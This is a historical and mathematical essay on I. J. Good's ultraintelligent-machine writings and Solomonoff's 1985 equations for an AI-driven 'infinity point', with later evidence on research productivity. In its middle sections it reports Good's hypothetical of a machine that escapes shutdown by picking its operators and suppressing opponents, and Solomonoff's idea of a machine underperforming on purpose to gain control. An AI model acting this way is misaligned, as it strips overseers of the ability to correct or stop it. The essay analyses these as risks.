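Good's argument begins with a machine that nobody knew how to build, and most of his 1965 paper discusses how it might be built. He proposed a theory of how the brain stores words and meanings, hoping that engineers could imitate it, but he gave no blueprint and deliberately left out transistors and other hardware. He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" and would learn much as a child does, from reward and punishment.

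The perceptron strongly influenced Good's interest in such circuits. In a 1996 interview that Barrat quotes, he recalled thinking that neural networks "were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine". In the 1965 paper he favoured networks more strongly, but allowed that the first machine might not contain one. In that case, he hoped his theory would at least be useful to psychologists.

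### Cell assemblies and subassemblies

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a thought is the joint activity of a large group of neurons, which he called a cell assembly. Good thought an assembly stays active for about half a second, while its neurons repeatedly make one another fire. During that time it inhibits the rest of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, enough to stop any other assembly from becoming very active. An assembly often represents a word or a familiar phrase, so a ten-second sentence uses about twenty assemblies in succession. The brain stores an assembly in the strengths of the connections between its neurons, which change with learning.

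Hebb's original version had no inhibition. His student P. M. Milner pointed out that activity would then spread until a single assembly filled the whole cortex. Good accepted Milner's remedy, which was to let neurons inhibit as well as excite one another. He also added a central control, an idea he took from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. The busier the cortex became, the more strongly this control would inhibit the parts that were still quiet.

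Good's main addition was the subassembly, a smaller and more densely connected group of neurons within an assembly. When an assembly tires and breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds, without dominating the cortex. They are a trace of what the person was just thinking, and they help determine which assembly becomes active next.

He illustrated this with people who can recite several hundred digits of π. If the brain has one assembly for each of the ten digits, the assembly for 6 can't determine the next digit on its own, because different digits follow 6 in different places. But if no run of six digits occurs twice in the stretch a person has memorized, the last six digits always determine the next one. For example, 5 follows 415926. The brain could keep track of all six if each digit's subassemblies died away one after another, since the ones still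 active would indicate how long ago each digit came up. Reciting too slowly should then make the person forget what comes next, and Good pointed out that the slowest speed at which someone can still recite would show how long subassemblies last.

To estimate how much of the cortex a single word occupies, Good compared the brain with a punched-card index. Each card carries twenty index terms, and each term has its own random set of holes. The cards can differ most when holes fill half the positions, which happens when each term uses a fraction $1 - 2^{-1/20}$ of them, or about a thirtieth. Good took the number twenty from the game of twenty questions and admitted that the result was not much better than a guess. If the fraction is a thirtieth, two unrelated assemblies in a cortex of five billion neurons share about five and a half million neurons, which is more than enough for subassemblies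 that link the two words. Seven unrelated assemblies would on average share less than one neuron, so the brain could not directly record an association among that many things.

### Why meaning needs a physical form

Good thought the brain stores meanings because this takes less storage than keeping sentences. People often remember for a long time what a sentence meant but seldom remember its wording. Suppose a hundred sentences can express each fact. A machine that stored sentences would need a hundred entries for every fact. To associate two facts, it would need 10,000 links, from each sentence for the first fact to each sentence for the second, while a machine that stored meanings would need only one. The hundred was a guess, but the reduction is large for any number near it.

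A machine could make the same saving by translating every sentence into one standard form. Good thought that a language for this would be extremely difficult to design, "perhaps even logically impossible". A neural network would not need one, because it could learn meanings from experience.

He also suggested a way to measure the meaning of a statement, by its effect on what a person thinks next. For a statement $s$, a possible next thought $A$, the preceding train of thought $T$ and the person's frame of mind $G$, he proposed

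$$\log \frac{P(A \mid T, G, s)}{P(A \mid T, G, \text{not } s)}$$

where the top line is the probability of $A$ after the person hears that $s$ is true and the bottom line is its probability after the person hears that $s$ is false. If somebody who hears that it is raining thinks next of an umbrella with probability 0.2, and somebody who hears that it is not raining does so with probability 0.02, the ratio is 10. Its logarithm is one entry in the meaning of "it is raining", and the full meaning has an entry for every possible thought in every situation. Good chose not to compare hearing the statement with hearing nothing. The result would then depend on how far the person already believed the statement, and he thought belief should have little to do with meaning.

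### A machine that works in parallel

Good concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once. Neurons are slow, but billions of them work at the same time. Good expected computer components to become about a million times as fast as neurons. If each of the cortex's five billion neurons counts as one operation, a computer that does one operation at a time would still be 5,000 times too slow. Each neuron also has thousands of connections, so the gap could be much wider. However, Good acknowledged that the brain may need so many neurons partly because they are unreliable, and that a machine with reliable parts could manage with fewer operations.

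His second reason concerned memory. He thought nobody could learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many, but finding the right one quickly was difficult. A vocabulary of 30,000 words contains 450 million pairs, and a computer that worked through lists of associated words in turn would be slow. The brain seems to search its whole memory at once.

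Wiring so many artificial neurons together would be expensive, so Good suggested giving them tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger. He proposed that a connection that had helped a neuron fire should have a small chance of growing one step stronger, and an unused connection a small chance of growing one step weaker. The chances had to be small, or the strengths would change too fast for the machine to be useful.

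Good believed that money and complexity could partly replace ingenuity. He wrote that a well-designed machine with a billion components might be able to become ultraintelligent by learning, and that a much less carefully designed one with ten thousand times as many components might do equally well.

### Comparison with the systems of 2026

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large artificial neural networks that run on chips that do many calculations at once. They store what they have learned in the strengths of their connections. They handle ordinary language with ease, as Good thought his machine would need to for people to teach it quickly. They learn to predict the next word from the words before it, and developers then train them further by reinforcement. Many can run programs and search databases, much as Good wanted his network to have an ordinary computer "at its beck and call" and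 a large information-retrieval system. Developers have also made the trade he described, improving AI with both larger networks and better designs.

One of his ideas for finding documents is even closer to later practice. He wanted a machine to associate "ferry" with "fare" even if only "bus" had appeared with "fare", because "ferry" and "bus" appear with similar words. In a single paragraph, he proposed starting from a table of how often each word occurs in each document and computing from it a vector, or list of numbers, for every word and document. The better a word's vector correlated with a document's, the more relevant the word would be to that document. Good thought the calculation would be exceedingly long. Latent semantic analysis, a technique from around 1990, works in much the same way, and language models also represent words as vectors.

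These systems do not use Good's subassembly theory. Their neurons are mostly calculations on digital chips, not separate devices linked by radio, and they do not form groups that compete for control of the network. A language model can refer back to any word in a long text, while Good's subassemblies fade within seconds or minutes. For learning, Good relied on small random changes to recently active connections. Modern training calculates how a slight change in each connection would affect the network's error and adjusts them all accordingly, so the network learns far more from each example.

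Good also expected a human instructor to teach the machine, which would be something like a robot, with sight, touch and artificial limbs. He thought most of the struggle would be to reach the intelligence of an ape. Developers instead trained networks on enormous quantities of text, and the networks learned to write fluent prose without anything like an ape's command of its surroundings. Good also thought the thinness of the cortex might matter, and suggested experiments with a network 50 neurons thick and 10,000 by 10,000 across. Designers of current systems largely ignore the brain's anatomy. Good was right about the general kind of machine, though Hebb and the perceptron's inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, deserve much of the credit. The parts of the design that were most his own have mostly not been needed.

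### The megakeynes

Because the first machine would be expensive, Good tried to estimate its value. The economist C. F. Carter had estimated that John Maynard Keynes, the most influential economist of the century, was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good made that figure a unit. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more than Keynes. With its help humanity might well never die out, so he thought that a value of one megakeynes (a million times Carter's figure, or £100,000 trillion) "might not be extravagant".

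Good said the machine would be worth more than Keynes "by definition", but he had defined it only as cleverer. He conceded in the same sentence that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do enormous harm rather than benefit.

Good guessed that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per neuron, but he doubted that anyone would provide more than a millikeynes. A millikeynes is a thousandth of Carter's figure, or £100 million (about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time). It is also a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures the money would be well spent even if the chance of success were only slightly better than one in a billion.

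Stakes that large make almost any project look worthwhile, but uncertainty about whether the machine would do good or harm can reverse that conclusion. If success is as likely to lose the world a megakeynes as to gain it one, the expected benefit is zero, and the millikeynes spent is wasted however likely the project is to succeed. Whether the machine is worth building then depends mainly on whether people can control it.

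### Dates and costs

Good made four forecasts in twelve years. The last is in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970), whose abstract puts the ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades". Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of early AI forecasts, gives a more exact date from the paper.

| Source | Forecast | Date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture, 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1988 | $100 million for a machine able to design a better one |
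| Essay, 1962 | A machine beyond the level of Newton, and the explosion | 1978 | $10^{8.7 \pm 1.0}$ dollars |
| Paper, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" by the end of the century | $100 billion to simulate a whole brain |
| Paper, 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years | None given in the abstract |

The cost of the machine in Good's 1962 essay works out at about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. He assumed a cortex of ten billion neurons, so this comes to five cents a neuron. In 1965 he allowed ten dollars a neuron, two hundred times as much. His central guess for the date, 1978, was twenty years after his 1958 IBM lecture, so it had not changed between 1958 and 1962. By 1970 he had moved it sixteen years later, to 1994.

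All of these dates have passed. By the end of 2026 AI systems had overtaken the best people at some kinds of intellectual work, but none met Good's definition by far surpassing everyone at all of them. He also expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, but commercial processors did not reach that speed until about 2000. He underestimated the spending, as companies have put far more than a millikeynes into AI, even allowing for a roughly tenfold rise in prices since 1965. Good expected impressive work by people and machines together to attract large grants from about 1980. Useful but limited AI did attract the money, but decades later and mostly from investors.

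Good was among the optimists even in an optimistic period. Muehlhauser cites a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27 per cent expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years and 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. Two years earlier, Good had given a central estimate of 24 years for a machine far beyond that level. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more cautious. In 1963 he remarked that even with ten billion circuit elements, people would not know how to connect them to simulate a brain. He thought artificial neural networks had a long-range future but did not expect spectacular results within a decade or two. His forecast was better than any of Good's. Good had mostly counted neurons and priced components, which gave him no way to estimate how long it would take to find a good method of training the networks.

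### From one machine to "extinction"

In the 1962 essay, Good worried that rival machines would come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, under United Nations control. If the first two were American and Russian, they could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

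Good's tone is playful, but his plan has a serious gap. Rival governments would probably give their machines rival aims, and he gave no reason why the machines would abandon them. He also let the machines decide whether to merge and did not explain how the United Nations would control the result. He seemed comfortable with the machines' influence, writing that people would accept their political and economic suggestions provided these were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

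By 1965, Good no longer took control for granted, as his condition that the machine be docile shows. He also raised the possibility that the human race would become redundant, and asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one.

The 1970 paper discusses the dangers in the most detail, in passages that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. Some people had proposed being ready to switch off the machine's power. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, and could suggest paying them well and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

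For most of this story the machine needs no physical power, only people who follow its advice. Good had counted on that deference in 1962, but in 1970 it makes the switch ineffective. Giving the machine no say over its own operators is the obvious safeguard, but a government that feared a rival might not keep to such a rule. The same timeline quotes the writer Cade, who had argued in 1966 that restricting what a machine knew would make its advice less useful, and that nations would have to hand control to machines or be dominated by nations that had. Good's story shows that a switch is little protection against a machine that wants to stay on, though it doesn't show that a machine would want this.

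Good thought these dangers deserved attention even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, because the consequences would be so large. He proposed an association to study them, but nobody took up the proposal at the time. He also hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980, four years before the earliest date in his forecast.

He also considered what would be lost if machines replaced people. If machines can't be conscious, he wrote, the result would be a "zombie world", busy and complex but with nobody to take an interest. He gave it a value of zero and preferred it to societies in which most people live in misery, whose value he thought was negative. The comparison gives no reason to prefer a zombie world to a tolerable human society. It also depends on whether machines can be conscious, which he had left open in 1965. A world of machines that feel pain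 could be worth much less than zero.

In 1982 Good considered how to make a machine ethical. He observed that philosophers had not solved the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, and he did not rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it to solve them. This resembles his earlier hope that the machine would explain how to control it, and it is risky for the same reason. It may be even riskier, because people who disagree about ethics have no agreed way to check the answer.

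Good's last known statement on the subject is from 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and reports that nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Writing in the third person, Good recalled that he had written in 1965 that man's survival depended on building the machine early. He now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and he compared people to lemmings.

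In the passage Barrat quotes, Good gave up on controlling the machines but did not withdraw his argument that an intelligence explosion would happen. Barrat nevertheless calls this a change of heart about the explosion. Good had known since 1958 that the machines might exterminate the human race, and in 1962 his answer to international rivalry was to merge the rival machines. As late as 1970 he still mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized cooperation between countries, but in 1998 he offered no such remedy. The note, which he never published, is good evidence of what he had come to fear, but it is only a few sentences long and contains little argument for it.

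## Solomonoff's 1985 growth equations

Good never estimated how quickly one round of machine design would follow another, or how the cost would change each round. Solomonoff's 1985 essay gives figures for both, but for a narrower process. He asked what would happen to the price of computing once machines joined the people working to lower it. In his equations the machines become cheaper and more numerous, but none of them has to be smarter than a person.

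### The milestones

The abstract of Solomonoff's essay promises six future milestones, and the essay itself adds one that had already happened.

| Milestone | Description | Solomonoff's timing |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth summer meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving, including creative problems | 1 to 50 years after 1985, with 2 to 25 "much more likely" |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps as little as 5 or 10 years after B |
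| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | The same as C |
| E | A machine that solves problems about as well as a person, in the fields it is meant for | A few years after C and D |
| F | A machine with about the capacity of the whole computer science community | Not much more than 10 years after E |
| G | A machine with many times that capacity | About 11 years from the start of his equations |

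Solomonoff thought the general theory was the bottleneck. It had to cover how a machine learns from data and its own experience, invents new concepts and stores information in a usable form. He thought that too few people were working on this, and that good graduate students were leaving because of the commercial success of expert systems. An expert system applies a large stock of facts about one field, such as medicine. Japan's "fifth generation" project was trying to combine many of them in one very fast computer. Solomonoff doubted that this would be enough, because expert systems imitate conscious reasoning and much of the interesting thinking people do may be unconscious.

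Attempts to build self-improving programs had gone poorly by 1985. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had failed to get their General Problem Solver, an early AI program, to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had found useful rules of thumb in several fields but no good ones for running itself. Solomonoff called a self-improving machine "a critical point" in the development of AI, but his equations don't include one and require only machines that can do the work of computer scientists.

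In *Algorithmic Probability and Friends* (Dowe, 2013), a memorial volume for Solomonoff, J. Storrs Hall questioned the order of the milestones, arguing that the general theory would probably come late. Engineers had built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the principles of thermodynamics, and Hall expected people to build working AIs by trial and error in the same way. He also doubted that self-improvement and reading were separate achievements, since most of what people learn comes from other people.

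Hall counted only the Dartmouth meeting as a milestone already reached. Eray Özkural, another contributor to the volume, counted two more in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011). He took Solomonoff's own theory of prediction, together with a search method by the mathematician Leonid Levin, to be the general theory, and a 2002 design called the Alpha architecture to be the self-improving machine. A milestone is not much use for dating later ones if two specialists can disagree about whether it has been reached.

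Özkural also described a route that needs no theory of intelligence. He calculated that if the energy efficiency of computing improved by 85 per cent a year, it would match that of the brain in 12 years. People could then run simulated brains faster than real ones and on less energy. This assumes that somebody knows how to simulate a brain. Solomonoff's equations would apply equally well to such machines.

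### The two equations

Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for the progress of computing. He thought that once a human-level machine existed, people could build ten thousand duplicates in about ten years. The first would be expensive to train, but they could copy its memory into the others at little cost. With as many artificial researchers as human ones, the amount of research would double, and he expected the cost of computing to halve every two years instead of every four.

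The equations extend this reasoning to a community of any size. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community at the start counting as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start. $R$ is the rate of spending on machines. If $R = 1$, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much capacity as the whole human community has. Solomonoff then wrote

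$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx \qquad\qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = Ac$$

with $t$ in years. In the first equation, the community grows by whatever the money buys. In the second, the percentage growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community, so twice as many researchers make the cost fall twice as fast. The number of people stays constant throughout, and so does the spending.

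Solomonoff chose $A$ to match past experience. If the community's size stays at 1, computing power per dollar should double every four years. That requires $e^{4A} = 2$, so $A = (\ln 2)/4 = 0.1733$, or about 17 per cent a year, compounded continuously.

To combine the equations, rewrite the second as $dx/dt = Acx$. The first gives $x = (1/R)\,dc/dt$, and substituting this on the right-hand side gives

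$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{A}{R}\,c\,\frac{dc}{dt}$$

The right-hand side is the rate of change of $Ac^2/2R$. So $x$ and $Ac^2/2R$ always rise by the same amount, and since $c$ and $x$ both start at 1,

$$x = 1 + \frac{A}{2R}\,(c^2 - 1)$$

Putting this back into the first equation leaves an equation for $c$ alone:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2 - 1)}{2} + R$$

At the start, $c^2 - 1$ is zero and the community grows only at the rate $R$. As it grows, the first term dominates, and the equation becomes very nearly $dc/dt = Ac^2/2$. This is hyperbolic growth, because the percentage growth rate, $Ac/2$, rises in proportion to $c$.

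When $dc/dt = Ac^2/2$, the quantity $1/c$ falls at a steady rate of $A/2$, or 0.087 a year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when $c$ becomes infinite. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". It arrives for any positive $R$, however small, because even slow spending eventually makes $c$ large enough for the squared term to dominate. If $R$ is zero, nobody buys any machines, the community stays at 1 and the cost of computing keeps halving every four years.

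Solomonoff gave the time to the infinity point for three rates of spending. It can also be calculated exactly, from the integral

$$T = \int_1^\infty \frac{dc}{R + A(c^2 - 1)/2}$$

| $R$ | Solomonoff's figure (years) | Exact figure (years) | Years until the community doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 | 15.1 |

Solomonoff's figures are all five to seven weeks too long, perhaps because he added up the growth in small steps. The error doesn't affect his argument.

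Money has surprisingly little effect. Spending a hundred times as much shortens the time to the infinity point from about 21 years to four and a half, and most of the saving comes before the community has doubled. After that, 3.6 years remain with the highest spending and 6.3 with the lowest. Once the community has grown a hundredfold, about six weeks remain at all three spending levels, because cheap computing then matters far more than the budget.

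### Eleven years at a tenth of a community a year

Solomonoff used the middle case, $R = 0.1$, for his forecast, and the table shows it in detail. The last column uses his estimate that the hardware for one human brain would cost $10,000 at the start.

| Size of the community | Years from the start | Time for the cost to halve | Hardware for one brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years | $10,000 |
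| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years | $2,800 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 1 year | $710 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months | $115 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks | $1.15 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 35 hours | 1 cent |
| Infinite | 11.0 | None | Nothing |

The community takes nearly half of the eleven years to double for the first time. It reaches ten times its original size 14 months before the end, and a thousand times its original size four days before the end. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, the cost of computing has halved 13 times, which would have taken 52 years at the old pace. Half of those halvings happen in the last year or so.

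For several years an observer would hardly notice the feedback. If people bought the same machines but the machines did no research, the price would keep halving every four years. After five years the community would be 1.80 times its original size, compared with 1.90 times when the machines do research. After eleven years it would be 4.3 times its original size, whereas in Solomonoff's equations it is infinite. Growth in the early years is therefore poor evidence for or against the model.

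### The date of 2036

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of these machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. With the price halving every four years, they would cost a thousandth as much, $100 million, in 2025. He started his equations from that point. Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community each year, so $R = 0.1$, and the infinity point would follow about 11 years later. He did not print the year, but these figures put it at about 2036.

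Total spending over those 11 years is only $110 million. The $100 million is a 2025 price that nobody has paid yet, since the equations start with no machines in the community. If someone already owned the ten thousand machines in 2025, $c$ would start at 2 and the wait would be 8.4 years.

The calendar also covers only hardware. It leads to 2036 only if somebody has worked out by 2025 how to make a human-level machine. Solomonoff's preferred range for the general theory, 1987 to 2010, leaves enough time. Ten more years for self-improvement and reading, and a few more for human-level problem solving, would produce the machine by the early 2020s. But his full range for the theory extends to 2035, and if the theory came that late, the hardware would be ready long before the software.

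An online transcription of Solomonoff's essay gives a much wider range for the last milestone, 2022 to 2076. The transcriber added up the gaps between milestones rather than using the price of hardware. For the early date, the transcriber allowed one year for the theory and five for self-improvement and reading; for the late date, 50 and ten. Both dates also include ten years for a human-level machine, ten for the duplicates and 11 for the equations, so most of the width comes from the time allowed for the theory. If the theory takes the 2 to 25 years that Solomonoff thought much more likely, the same sum gives 2023 to 2051.

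Solomonoff did not forecast either date in the transcriber's range. The early date conflicts with his price trend because it assumes the equations start in 2011, when ten thousand machines would still have cost about $1.1 billion. At spending of $10 million a year, the infinity point would then have been 22 years away, not 11. The late date depends on taking "a few years" to mean ten.

Solomonoff made another forecast in a later talk, which he summarized in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*. He put the halving time for the cost of computing at about 18 months and thought people already understood machine learning well enough for AI to begin shortening it. He would be "much surprised" if the singularity took as much as 20 years. The abstract is dated 2003, but *Ray Solomonoff*, a selected bibliography, places the talk at Dartmouth's anniversary conference in July 2006, so the 20 years ended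 in 2023 or, more probably, in July 2026. A halving time of 18 months would also shorten the last stage of his 1985 calendar, since with $R = 0.1$ the equations would reach infinity in 5.6 years.

### Solomonoff's doubts about the model

Solomonoff did not believe the equation's infinite solution. He wrote that when an equation in science has an infinite solution, it has usually stopped being valid before reaching that point. He claimed only that growth by a factor of at least 100 in the 11 years seemed "very likely", and that this would be enough to reach the last milestone.

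Solomonoff thought the weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. They had done so only because engineers had repeatedly found radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could see enough new ones coming for "several more orders of magnitude" (tenfold improvements). Beyond that, he had only faith, based on past performance, that the trend would continue.

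Solomonoff's forecast requires computing to become a thousand times cheaper by 2025, and then almost nine thousand times cheaper again before the community has grown a hundredfold. That is nearly seven tenfold improvements, with the last four coming within 11 years. The equations also hold $A$ constant, which assumes that each halving of the cost of computing takes no more research than the one before. Later evidence on chip research has put this assumption in doubt.

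Even if researchers never ran out of ideas, they would still have to build the computers. Hall pointed out that faster computers depend on factories, chip-making equipment and the transport of raw materials, any of which could delay the rest. In Solomonoff's equations, the cost of computing halves every two weeks when the community is a hundred times its original size. A new generation of chips would have to go from design to delivery in those two weeks, and the next generation would have even less time.

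Hall also objected that the model uses up infinite resources in a finite time. He had in mind a simpler version of the argument, in which each generation of computers takes half as long to develop as the last and costs the same. Infinitely many generations then fit into a finite time, and their total cost is infinite. But in Solomonoff's own equations, spending is fixed per year, not per generation, so the bill never exceeds $110 million. Instead, the computing power that a dollar buys becomes infinite, which is no easier to believe.

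Solomonoff added two second thoughts after finishing the essay. In one, he said he might have underestimated the hardware cost of a human brain by a factor of 3 to 10. With costs halving every four years, that would delay the infinity point by 6 to 13 years, to between 2042 and 2049.

The other worked in the opposite direction. He suspected he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the computer science community, by at least the same factor and probably much more. Two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, and good communication between them raises their output far above that. People communicate mostly in words, which carry very little of what is in their heads. The parts of one large machine could share everything, so a machine with $n$ times the capacity of a person should do much more than $n$ times the work. Good had made a similar point in 1962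 when he compared human committees with machines.

Solomonoff thought the two corrections would partly cancel. Their effects on the date do, but the second would also change the equations, in which research is proportional to capacity. If research rises faster than capacity, the feedback is stronger throughout. For example, if research rose with the square of the community's size, the infinity point in the middle case would come after 6.9 years instead of 11. Solomonoff did not choose a rule of this kind, and he gave no measurements that could be used to choose one. The gain also depends on building one well-connected machine, because ten thousand separate duplicates that communicated as people do would not produce it.

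### What he expected for society

Solomonoff illustrated the effect of a scientific community a hundred times as large by listing some products of the previous hundred years, among them relativity, quantum mechanics, cars, aeroplanes, fusion bombs, lasers and computers, and asking readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year. This illustration fits a community that grows a hundredfold and then levels off. In his equations, the community reaches that size only six weeks before the infinity point, so it never stays at that size for a year.

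Solomonoff worried mainly about how people would cope with so much technology at once. He thought they had gained little from nuclear energy, even after decades to think about it. He hoped the machines could explain each new technology in terms people could follow, and he thought people would be foolish to use one that the machines couldn't explain that way. He also hoped the machines could predict the effects of a policy before anyone adopted it.

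Solomonoff noted that publishing a machine's prediction can change what happens. In some cases no prediction would come true if published, and in others any of several would. For example, many people might be hurt if the machine predicted that they would be, and nobody might be hurt if it predicted that instead. He suggested giving the machine "ethical guidelines" for choosing between such predictions, or having a person decide which one to publish.

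Whoever makes that choice decides what happens, so a machine that makes it has power over people even if it only answers questions. This is the closest the essay comes to the problem of control. Solomonoff warned that people might use the machines unwisely, but he hardly considered that the machines might have aims of their own. He did not ask whether the machine would follow its guidelines, or what people could do if it didn't. The essay leaves out the danger described in Good's 1970 story, in which a machine gains power through the advice it gives.

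Solomonoff had thought about that danger before. In a 1967 report, which Dowe quotes, he wrote that artificial intelligence would probably arrive as "a sudden occurrence" and that many people should think hard about the problems beforehand. One section concerns "the ambitious subordinate", a machine that might, for example, deliberately perform badly to gain control over its operator. According to the abstract, he also proposed a remedy. None of this reappears in the 1985 essay, although its forecast of a hundredfold expansion within 11 years made the problem more urgent. According to a 2006 newspaper report that Grace Solomonoff quotes, he still often thought about the dark side of technology, but the report's example was that weapons might become easier to produce.

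## What happens to Solomonoff's forecast when its assumptions are tested

Solomonoff's infinity point depends on the assumption that a community of a given size takes the same time to halve the price of computing, whether it is the first halving or the thirtieth. If each halving is harder than the last, the loop between cheaper computing and more researchers may still accelerate, or it may slow down.

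### A threshold for the infinity point

Two exponents make his second equation more general:

$$\frac{d \ln x}{dt} = A\,c^{\lambda}\,x^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If researchers duplicate one another's work, it is below 1. Solomonoff's afterthought about the advantages of one well-connected machine amounts to a $\lambda$ above 1. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find as computing improves. If it is 0.2, each doubling of $x$ takes a community of the same size 15 per cent longer than the one before, because $2^{0.2}$ is about 1.15. Solomonoff's original equation has $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

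Spending is still constant, so $dc/dt = Rx$ as before. Dividing $dx/dt$ by $dc/dt$ removes time:

$$\frac{dx}{dc} = \frac{A}{R}\,c^{\lambda}\,x^{-\beta}$$

Multiplying both sides by $x^{\beta}$ and integrating from the starting point, where $c$ and $x$ are both 1, gives

$$\frac{x^{1+\beta}-1}{1+\beta} = \frac{A}{R}\cdot\frac{c^{1+\lambda}-1}{1+\lambda}$$

Once the community is large, $x$ is very nearly proportional to $c^{p}$, where $p = (1+\lambda)/(1+\beta)$. Since $dc/dt = Rx$, the community's growth rate is too.

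If $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, then $p$ is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and the community becomes infinite at a finite date. If they are equal, $p$ is 1 and growth is exponential. If $\lambda$ is smaller, the percentage growth rate keeps falling. $R$ does not appear in $p$, so more money can't create an infinity point, though it can bring one nearer if $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) reaches the same threshold with a model in which AI improves its own efficiency on a fixed stock of hardware. He credits Solomonoff with treating computing power as research labour long before the economists did. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) express the condition as a ratio, $\lambda/\beta$, which must exceed 1 for growth to be hyperbolic.

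### The evidence from chips

The best-known attempt to measure $\beta$ is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 2017 working paper adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of the spending at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung went on semiconductors. It then divides the total by the average income of men with university degrees, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, because research budgets also pay for equipment and materials. Between 1971 and 2014 this measure rose by 6.8 per cent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35 per cent a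 year. If $\lambda$ is 1, $\beta$ is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2.

The eighteenfold rise in research is compatible with Solomonoff's forecast, because $\beta$ for chips is 0.2, far below the threshold of 1 and so on the explosive side. For $\beta$ to reach 1, research would have had to grow as fast as the number of transistors, by a factor of about three million instead of 18.

The table shows Solomonoff's middle case for several values of $\beta$, with $\lambda = 1$, $R = 0.1$ and a price that initially halves every four years.

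| $\beta$ | Basis | Years to the infinity point | Years until the community is 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Solomonoff's assumption | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| 0.2 | Chips, main estimate | 14.6 | 14.0 |
| 0.39 | Chips, counting only Intel's research | 20.4 | 17.8 |
| 1 | The threshold | Never | 36 |
| 3.4 | The whole US economy | Never | 154 |

The main estimate delays the infinity point by less than four years. The infinity point remains even under the measure that counts only Intel, whose semiconductor research grew 347-fold. If computing behaved like the US economy as a whole, a hundredfold expansion would take a century and a half.

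Solomonoff's $x$ stands for computing power per dollar, not density. But if research rose by 6.8 per cent a year while computing power per dollar rose at the 17 per cent he assumed, $\beta$ would again be 0.39.

The value of $\lambda$ is an assumption, and steady growth rates can't confirm it, because they determine only the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$. If $\lambda$ is 0.75, the same data give a $\beta$ of 0.15, and chips stay on the same side of the threshold. More seriously, dividing one growth rate by another can give the wrong ratio. Erdil and colleagues got 2.4 for a chess program this way, but a model fitted to the detailed data gave 0.83, on the other side of the threshold. The ratio for chips is 5, so an error of the same size would still leave it at about 1.7. Erdil and colleagues also found only weak evidence that measured research affected productivity at all in the data for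 the whole economy, and they suspect similar problems in the other cases.

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) reduced the eighteenfold rise in research. Counting only semiconductor research makes the rise eightfold, which is also the lowest figure in the working paper. Some of that research went into solar cells, sensors and other products, which might halve the rise to fourfold. If the most talented engineers had also left for software, effective research might not have risen at all. If ageing firms had also become half as good at using ideas, ideas for chips would have become easier to find. The last three adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues think it implausible that research did not rise. In reply, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that as many researchers of constant quality were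 working on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

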